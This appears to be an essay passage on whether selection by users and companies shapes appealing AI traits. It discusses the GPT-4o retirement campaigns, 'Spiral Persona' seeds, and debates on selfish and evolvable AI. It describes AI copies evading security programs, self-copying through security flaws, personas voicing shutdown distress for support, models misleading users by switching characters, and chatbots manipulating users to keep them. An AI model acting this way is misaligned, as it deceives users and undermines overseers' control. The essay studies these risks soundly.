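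Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Nearly 23,000 of them gave a reason for keeping the model. Of those, 37 per cent cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent the style or quality of its answers, and 29 per cent users' rights. A post could fall into two categories. Only about 2 per cent of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another model.

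Both studies describe campaigners, who may differ greatly from other users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, or about ten posts each. Lai warns that people writing for an audience may amplify their grief. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as the one in dispute.

The August protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. That counts as support, but staying in service does not by itself give a model descendants, just as being adopted does not give a neutered dog offspring.

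The second campaign failed. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Wu counted more posts around this date than in August, so the volume of protest cannot explain why the first campaign succeeded. OpenAI's explanation is that its newer models now offered what people had liked about GPT-4o. It may also have had fewer customers to lose.

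Programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API), as the company's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirmed. But on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the newest version left dated from November 2024, so the model still called GPT-4o was not the one many campaigners knew. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API.

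The campaign was still going in October 2026, when the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) a supporter's new demand that OpenAI publish the weights of GPT-4o and adopt an archive policy for retired models. Publishing the weights would make selection by users much more plausible. Users cannot copy the model while only OpenAI holds the weights. If they were published, anyone with suitable computers could run the model, alter it and share the result, and the altered versions that people liked best could multiply.

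The best evidence that attachment influenced later models is OpenAI's statement that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company said it had improved their personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. If so, designers deliberately gave the newer models something people had loved in GPT-4o, much as Disney's artists redrew Mickey Mouse. OpenAI also had a reason to stress how closely the new models resembled GPT-4o, since it was telling users that they no longer needed the old model. Fortune reported that GPT-4o's defenders found GPT-5.2 comparatively cold.

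OpenAI was also trying to reduce some of the attachment. Wu notes that the company counted a drop in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that it might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. A company that wants people to like its product without depending on it may keep some of the traits that attract affection and remove others.

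### Prompts and personas that users copy

Users cannot copy GPT-4o, but they can copy text that makes a model behave in a certain way. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a loose online movement built around such text. Lopez searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand and recorded 115 cases. In a typical one, a user announced in spring 2025 that an AI had "awakened", then posted a long statement by the persona about its own consciousness. Posts about the user's earlier interests gave way to posts written mostly by the AI. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas because so many wrote about spirals, apparently as a symbol of consciousness and growth.

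Many users then began a project with their persona. Some published "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", files that define one persona so that a user can restore it later or move it to another model. Some posted manifestos, often hoping that companies would train future models on them, and some campaigned for AI rights. Reposting, archiving and advocacy are forms of support.

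Seeds seem to pass something on, since about half of the few Lopez tried produced the right sort of persona, even in GPT-5. A seed that works can also spread like a chain letter if the new persona encourages its user to share more seeds.

But Lopez did not measure whether some seeds spread further than others. We cannot tell whether the more appealing seeds left more copies without counts like those Adamic and colleagues had for Facebook posts. There is little doubt about the attachment itself, as Lopez found that the relationships often became romantic and that many people mourned GPT-4o in August 2025 as a friend or lover.

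The shared imagery is not good evidence of copying either. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, and his reason is that users were upset to find ideas they had thought were their own in other people's posts. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* also says that the behaviour usually appeared without a seed, but it follows Lopez's text closely and so adds little independent support. GPT-4o started the vast majority of the cases. The simplest explanation is that one model gave many people similar text.

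The timing fits that explanation. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next few months and a sudden rise at the start of April. Lopez suspects the update of 27 March rather than the flattering version, which came too late to have started the rise. A change to the model would reach all its users at once, while a prompt passed from person to person would probably spread more gradually. One could test this by starting thousands of new conversations with the March version, without a seed, and counting how often spirals appeared, but outsiders can no longer do that because OpenAI has withdrawn the model.

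Similar themes also appeared without human selection. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used repeated rounds of mutation and selection to breed texts that spread among AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. Talk of consciousness, persistence and resonance kept appearing in these texts, largely regardless of their subject. Such language may therefore have become common in the Reddit posts for reasons other than its appeal to people. However, the models may have learned some of it from those posts during training.

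In the comments on Lopez's post, one critic argued that people may share these texts because they believe a sentient being needs their help, much as Christians spread scripture because they believe it is true. On that view, the text's style matters less than its claim to come from a conscious AI. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity play a part but thought many users also enjoyed the sense of importance the AI gave them. An experimenter could separate these motives by showing people the same text with and without the claim of consciousness and recording which version they shared.

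Lopez's evidence is also limited because it comes from one person's search of public posts, which largely misses people who keep a persona to themselves. Lopez names heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group of ordinary ChatGPT users. Lopez's estimate of the total, from about 2,000 people to tens of thousands, is little more than a guess.

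### Checking Douglas's predictions

Lopez compared the harmful personas to parasites. Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, examined what would follow from that comparison. He argued that the copied unit is the underlying meme, a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona can therefore be friendly while the meme spreads at its users' expense. By the same reasoning, personas that express distress at being shut down could become common because expressing distress brings support, whether or not they feel it.

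Douglas based his predictions on a trade-off in biology. A parasite that takes more from its host may reproduce faster, but not if the host dies before passing it on. Similarly, a persona that depends on a long private relationship needs a user who can still cope with daily life. One that spreads through Reddit needs the user only as long as the posts continue, and one that spreads through training data needs the user only for the upload. Douglas expected distinct variants to develop for these routes within about a year, and he expected the most harmful ones on the routes that depend least on the user.

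He also expected behaviour that helps the personas get copied, such as sharing seeds and calling for AI rights, to outlast arbitrary decoration such as spirals and alchemical symbols. If companies tried to suppress the personas, he expected subtler ones to replace them within months.

Douglas said in advance what would count against his account. If the phenomenon still looked as uniform in late 2026, with the same dynamics, imagery and kind of user, that would be evidence against strong selection. If individual personas often used several routes at once, the comparison with parasites would be less useful. Lopez's cases from 2025 already look like examples of personas using several routes, since the same user might keep up a romance with a persona, publish seeds and write manifestos for future training data.

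The little evidence since then leans towards uniformity. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (August 2026) still describes the spiral as the central image in communities concerned with AI sentience, but it cites Lopez for this, so it may partly describe the previous year. There is no clear sign of the separate variants that Douglas expected.

The phenomenon also seems to have shrunk. When Lopez went back to the original cases in December 2025, only about half were still active. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk thought such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number. One commenter on Douglas's essay thought new cases had largely stopped with the end of GPT-4o, and took this as a sign that the behaviour came from that model's training. If the meme could move easily between models, losing one model should have had less effect.

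*Mind Viruses* provides some evidence about another route Douglas discussed, spread from one AI system to another. He suggested that once people are no longer involved in the copying, nothing selects against harm to them. In the experiment, harmful messages generally spread less well than benign ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all spread. So selection can produce text that spreads between models, at least when researchers score each version and derive new ones from the best. But the models' training may limit the spread of harmful text.

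Evidence on the training-data route is harder to get. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) describes a collection of texts designed for studying it. Sydney was a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 whose original instructions leaked. The researchers had 12 models write children's stories under three conditions: with no persona instructions, with the leaked instructions, and with a prompt meant to bring out what the models had learned about Sydney in training. The 4,536 stories let researchers look for signs of the persona in models that Microsoft never set up to play it.

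All this makes strong selection on Spiral Personas doubtful but doesn't rule it out. Douglas warned that variants might take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small, because there would be few rounds of copying. Lopez treated alchemical triangles as a good sign of such a persona, but anyone who searches for triangles and spirals will miss variants that have dropped them, so the personas may look more uniform than they are. A fairer check would collect prompts by what they ask readers to do, such as paste them into a chatbot, and compare the imagery and number of copies in 2025 with those in 2026.

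## Where comparisons with dogs, flowers and memes mislead about trained AI

Selection on copied personas looks weak so far, but some researchers expect selection to shape AI systems strongly and make them dangerous. They reason from the evolution of animals and plants, so their argument depends on how closely AI development resembles biological evolution.

### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in how fast variants spread. He reasons that AI systems differ in goals and abilities, that developers reuse the designs and data of old systems in new ones, and that companies copy whatever performs well.

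Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. This requires no intent. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs does not plan to spread his genes, but their deaths make the mother ready to mate again sooner. Hendrycks expects competition between companies to have a similar effect. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught, the second AI has more options and will tend to win business.

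Some of his examples involve affection. People are more likely to protect an AI that says "ouch" or begs them not to turn it off, whether or not it feels anything. They are also more likely to grow attached to an AI that is charming or imitates a dead relative, and to be outraged if someone proposes destroying it. The campaign to keep GPT-4o partly fits this prediction. Users protested, but OpenAI still retired the model from ChatGPT.

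Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks lists car designs, legal systems and musical genres among the things that meet them. Knowing that something meets the conditions is therefore little help in predicting which traits will spread, and his prediction depends mainly on the claim that competition rewards selfishness.

### Darwinian spaces and domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework of Darwinian spaces. It rates an evolving population on several scales, such as how accurately its members copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. The ratings serve as coordinates that place the population at a point in an abstract space.

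Clear cases of Darwinian evolution lie close together in this space, and doubtful ones lie further out. Most computer viruses are doubtful cases because they copy themselves at different rates but do not mutate. An empire is another, because it can outgrow its rivals without producing anything that counts as offspring.

Boudry and Friederich place AI development well away from the clear cases. Four of the scales show how it differs from the evolution of flowers and dogs:

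| | Wild flowers | Pet dogs | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The same | Mostly training and engineers' changes |
| Size of each change | Usually small | Usually small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From parents | From parents | From earlier models and from rival companies' ideas |
| Selection | By pollinators and growing conditions, with no plan | Largely by people | By companies, customers and regulators |

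Dogs therefore resemble AI models in who selects them, but resemble flowers in how they vary and inherit.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is whether selection is blind or guided by people who can foresee its results. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. His conditions for natural selection cover every kind of selection, including a breeder's, but the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from blind selection. When people choose, the result depends on what they want. Breeders who wanted obedient dogs got rid of aggressive ones, while breeders of fighting dogs kept them.

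Hendrycks had already rejected this distinction. In his view, a company under pressure from rivals has to choose whatever keeps it competitive, so its choices are hardly free. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad records and regulators set strict standards. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than an aircraft and that engineers understand it less well.

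Pressure to please customers could make an AI less likely to dominate people but more likely to flatter them. Competition rewards airlines for safety because passengers want safe flights, and it may reward chatbots for affection and agreement because many users like them.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domestic if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domestic, because most choose their own mates. A weapon system could be fully domestic and still very dangerous. AI systems have so far been domestic, because people decide which ones to build and release. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve selfish traits and become a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money.

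### The dispute over evolvable AI

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher think this danger is closer. In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term for AI whose components, ways of learning and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Parasitic programs have already evolved in one small ecosystem, Tierra, a closed computer simulation where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

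According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding AI could go wrong. They contrast AI with animals, which people bred for traits that did not weaken human control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape control. The contrast understates what breeders did, since many selected animals that were easier to control, as Belyaev's team did when it bred the tamest foxes. Developers can also select AI for obedience, but a more capable system may be better at appearing obedient.

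Imperfect control can favour whatever evades it, as hand weeding favoured barnyard grass that looked like rice. Suppose 10 of 10,000 unauthorised copies of an AI are unusually good at hiding. If a security program removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, about 100 ordinary and 5 evasive copies remain. The evasive share has risen from 0.1 per cent to nearly 5 per cent.

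In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that current AI is still far from an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites programs that write code, tests the new versions and uses them to produce more. Boudry calls this breeding, because people chose the tests that decide which versions succeed.

The two sides also disagree about models whose weights anyone can download. Müller and colleagues think the spread of these models looks more like ecology than breeding, because so many users and companies alter and copy them. Boudry points out that thousands of people bred dogs and crops without any central plan, and that their different tastes led to very different breeds. This is true of dogs in general, but separate breeders who share a taste can also select for the same traits. Short-muzzled breeds became popular in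 many countries, and a liking for flattery may be just as widespread among AI users.

Müller and colleagues add that an online platform may select for engagement even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes, where the harm comes from people's aims rather than from blind evolution. This distinction helps show who is responsible, but a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot is no better off for it.

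That summer, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) wrote in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting security flaws. They accepted that this copying is not yet evolution, but said it could lead to it.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders also judged dogs by their visible traits for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. But he and Friederich had themselves mentioned potato breeding that accidentally produced poisonous varieties. An AI, unlike a potato, might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would need a selfish motive before it had any reason to hide one, so this kind of deception cannot explain how selection first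 produced selfishness. They do not claim to rule out deception with another origin.

It is also unclear how much human control separates a breeder scenario from an ecosystem one. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable criteria for when a system is evolvable enough to need special controls.

An AI that escaped human control would still begin with the traits its makers had trained into it, perhaps including those that made people fond of it. In the same way, feral dogs are not wolves, as a reader of Boudry's essay on the brooms pointed out. They descend from animals people bred, and are still more likely to lick a person than to bite.

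### Training changes the model itself

Developers can change an existing model by training it, whereas a breeder can change a population only by choosing which animals reproduce and waiting for their offspring.

Training on ratings still needs variation, because people can rate only the answers a model produces. Suppose a chatbot gives an affectionate farewell in 1 of every 100 goodbyes, and each round of training doubles the odds of that farewell. After seven rounds, it appears in about 56 per cent of goodbyes. If the model never produces affectionate farewells, ratings cannot make them more common. But developers can write such farewells themselves and train the model on them, whereas a breeder has to wait for a suitable puppy.

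Training on one behaviour can also change others. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, offers an explanation. A language model first learns to continue human text, which requires it to predict the behaviour of many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one character, called the Assistant. Each answer in this training is evidence of what sort of character the Assistant is.

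In some experiments, models trained to insert security flaws into code also began to express a desire to harm people. This broader change did not appear when researchers changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for flawed code. According to the persona account, adding flaws suggests a malicious character unless the user asked for them, in which case it suggests an obedient one.

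Rewarding affectionate farewells might similarly make a chatbot more affectionate in general, or more reluctant to disagree. This would resemble Darwin's correlation of growth, but the behaviours would be linked because they tend to occur together in human characters.

Direct training makes unintended appeal more worrying in AI than in dogs, because an appealing trait can become common within days and reach every user of a model at once. Direct training also makes mistakes easier to correct. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, whereas breeders would need many generations to give pugs longer muzzles again.

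### Control of copying and deliberate design

A few companies control the copying of ChatGPT and similar products, so these systems are less likely than a weed or a chain letter to spread against everyone's wishes. This protection is weaker for models with published weights. Central control also means that one company's bad decision can affect hundreds of millions of people, while a dog breeder's affects a few litters.

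People can control what gets copied without planning the result, as OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o showed. Darwin's unconscious selection counts as domestic selection by Boudry and Friederich's standard, but the people doing it don't foresee where it will lead. It is therefore a better comparison for accidental flattery in AI than blind evolution or breeding to a kennel club's written standard.

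Boudry and Friederich also discourage describing domestic breeding from the gene's point of view. They find it misleading to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into copying them by making the dog cute, when human taste already explains the dog's looks. Their advice works well for floppy ears that a breeder wanted, but less well when a trait spreads against the selector's own aims, as flattery did when a company was trying to train its AI for accuracy.

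Companies can also make a chatbot appealing on purpose. Marks and colleagues write that developers could handle emotional language by training a model to deny having emotions, training it to express whatever emotions users like best, giving it a standard statement of uncertainty, or interfering as little as possible. Marks and colleagues do not say which is best, but warn that denial could backfire because a model that has learned from human text might treat the Assistant as a character who has feelings and is hiding them.

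Deliberate design is more worrying than accidental selection if a company profits from users' dependence, because the company can test many versions of its chatbot's farewell message and keep the one that brings the most people back. But unlike an orchid that attracts bees without offering nectar, a company can decide to stop. Regulators can question it about its tests, and users can complain.

### Emotional language from human text

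Even a very appealing trait may have little to do with users' preferences. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in the later training of Anthropic's Claude models that would directly reward the distress and joy they sometimes express. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did, so training for good play would be unlikely to favour the panic. Marks and colleagues think it more likely that the models express emotion because they predict that a person in the same position would.

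If so, emotional language resembles the dog's eyebrow muscle, which probably existed before dogs did. Marks and colleagues make a similar comparison with vertebrate forelimbs, where evolution adapted the same set of bones for several purposes. In their account, later training adapts characters the model has already learned to imitate.

The evidence about emotion is suggestive but indirect. Researchers know of no direct reward, but an indirect one is still possible, such as raters preferring warm answers in general. The text used to train new models also includes conversations with older chatbots. If users posted the conversations they found most touching, their preferences may have influenced what later models learned to imitate. One model could then inherit a trait from human text, and users could partly select that trait in the next model.

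The comparison with the dog's eyebrow muscle also misleads because much emotional writing came from people who wanted to move a reader, including novelists, advertisers and lovers. A model trained on that writing can reproduce language designed to be moving, even if the model has no intent of its own. The muscle did not evolve to affect people, whatever it first did for wild canids. Inherited emotional language is therefore more worrying than an inherited eyebrow muscle, because it suits its human audience from the start.

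### Adapting to one person

A chatbot can change its approach from one message to the next, whereas a flower is the same colour for every bee and a chain letter carries the same threat to every reader. A cat can learn which purr gets it fed, but this probably takes many meals.

A trained AI may also be able to predict how a particular person will react. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which a woman asks a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A Claude model continued the story by having him write a lukewarm reference, which required keeping track of what each character knew and wanted. The same ability could help a chatbot predict that a lonely user will find it hard to leave after an affectionate goodbye.

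The most serious weakness in comparing trained AI with dogs, flowers and memes is that an AI system might be capable of intending to appeal to people. This possibility also makes AI more worrying than any of them. The pollinator experiments show that appeal doesn't require intent, but they don't rule out intent in a system that might be capable of it.

Intending a reaction requires both being able to predict it and acting in order to produce it, so prediction alone does not prove intent. A chatbot might represent a user's sadness and answer kindly simply because kind people in its training text answer sad people that way.

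Boudry denies that current language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth's false eye spots are deceptive in this sense because fooling a predator helps the moth's genes survive. In his view, a language model in use has nothing comparable at stake. When it declares undying love, it produces only the appearance of love, much as it would if asked to continue a romance novel.

Boudry is right that a declaration of love is poor evidence of love, but he goes too far in saying that a model's future does not depend on its effect on people. Ratings and return visits influence which versions a company keeps and how it trains the next ones. Intent also does not require a personal stake, since a shop assistant on a fixed salary can still flatter a customer to make a sale. So Boudry's argument is stronger against a model having self-interest than against it having intent.

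### A chatbot that says it will miss the user

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are moving to a rival service, and it replies, "I'll miss you." At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Why the reply appears | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | People in the training text say it when they part | The model says it about as often before its training as an assistant |
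| Reward | Ratings or return visits favoured such replies | It becomes common in a model trained on that feedback, but not in an otherwise identical one trained without it |
| Design | Staff wanted the chatbot to say it | Instructions or example answers ask for it, and it becomes rare when staff remove them |
| Intent | The model predicts the effect on the user and replies in order to produce it | The reply changes when only its likely effect changes |

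A company that has kept the version of its model from before assistant training can test for imitation by comparing it with the trained version. Marks and colleagues made this comparison for a different behaviour. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to decide the chatbot's next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 messages of this type, the version without assistant training usually gave each outcome a probability of about half, so the preference must have come from later training rather than from imitation of the original text.

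A similar comparison of farewells could show that several explanations are partly right. Suppose "I'll miss you" appears in 4 per cent of a model's goodbyes before any assistant training, 5 per cent after training on written examples and 30 per cent after training on ratings. The sentence would have come from imitation, and reward would have made it common. Similarly, people could have strengthened dogs' brow raises without creating the muscle.

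Researchers would still need to know what the raters had rewarded. They could train another copy on the same ratings but leave out every conversation that contained a goodbye. If affectionate farewells still became common, they would be a by-product of rewarding warmth elsewhere. A company could also test whether the sentence itself brings users back by adding it to a random half of its goodbyes and counting how many users return. If it made no difference, selection for return visits could not have favoured the sentence, although raters might still have liked it.

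Evidence of design would come mainly from company records. But a company that deliberately made its AI warm, with an instruction to "be warm", might get the farewell as a side effect that nobody there had thought of.

Intent is the hardest explanation to test, because a system trying to keep its users would adapt to the listener, but so would a considerate character. Researchers could separate the two by giving the chatbot notes about two people, one who enjoys affectionate goodbyes but always leaves anyway, and one who finds them upsetting but tends to stay after hearing them. A considerate character should say "I'll miss you" to the first person, while a system trying to keep its users should say it to the second.

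Researchers could also look inside the model. Marks and colleagues cite experiments that found internal patterns representing traits such as sycophancy and sarcasm. When researchers strengthened one of these patterns, the model showed more of the corresponding trait. If they found the pattern that represents the user's likely reaction, they could suppress it. If the farewell then disappeared while the model's general warmth remained, that would be better evidence of intent than the reply alone.

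Asking the chatbot to explain its farewell would be much less useful, because the explanation could come from imitation, reward or design just as easily as the farewell did. A Claude model running a vending machine business once falsely told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

### When selected behaviour becomes intended

One objection to these tests is that selection and intent may be impossible to separate in a system that learns. Training might first make "I'll miss you" a habit because users who hear it tend to return. Further training might then favour a model that predicts which users will respond and says it only to them, so that the behaviour is both selected and intended. Similarly, a child can first cry from pain and later learn to cry for attention, with no clear moment of change.

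Marks and colleagues describe a possibility that is even harder to classify. A model trained to hold users' attention might learn a simple mechanism, which they call a router, that switches between characters until one keeps the user engaged. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters did.

One example is a model that can play two characters: Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The user would be misled either way, but in the second case neither character would have lied.

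A chatbot could switch to a sincerely affectionate character whenever a user seemed about to leave. That character would not be trying to manipulate anyone, but the system as a whole would be using affection to keep the user. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether to count the mechanism that switches characters as having goals of its own. They expect it to be fairly crude, and to work less reliably in situations unlike those in its training.

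The objection is right that there is no sharp boundary, but the differences still matter in practice. A habit is likely to continue after it stops working, until new training changes it. A router is likely to respond to familiar signs that a user is leaving and may miss unfamiliar ones. A system that represents the consequences of its words could change its behaviour as soon as it learned something new about the user. Developers can probably remove "I'll miss you" by penalising the sentence if it is only a habit, but a system that is trying to keep the user may just find another sentence that works equally well.
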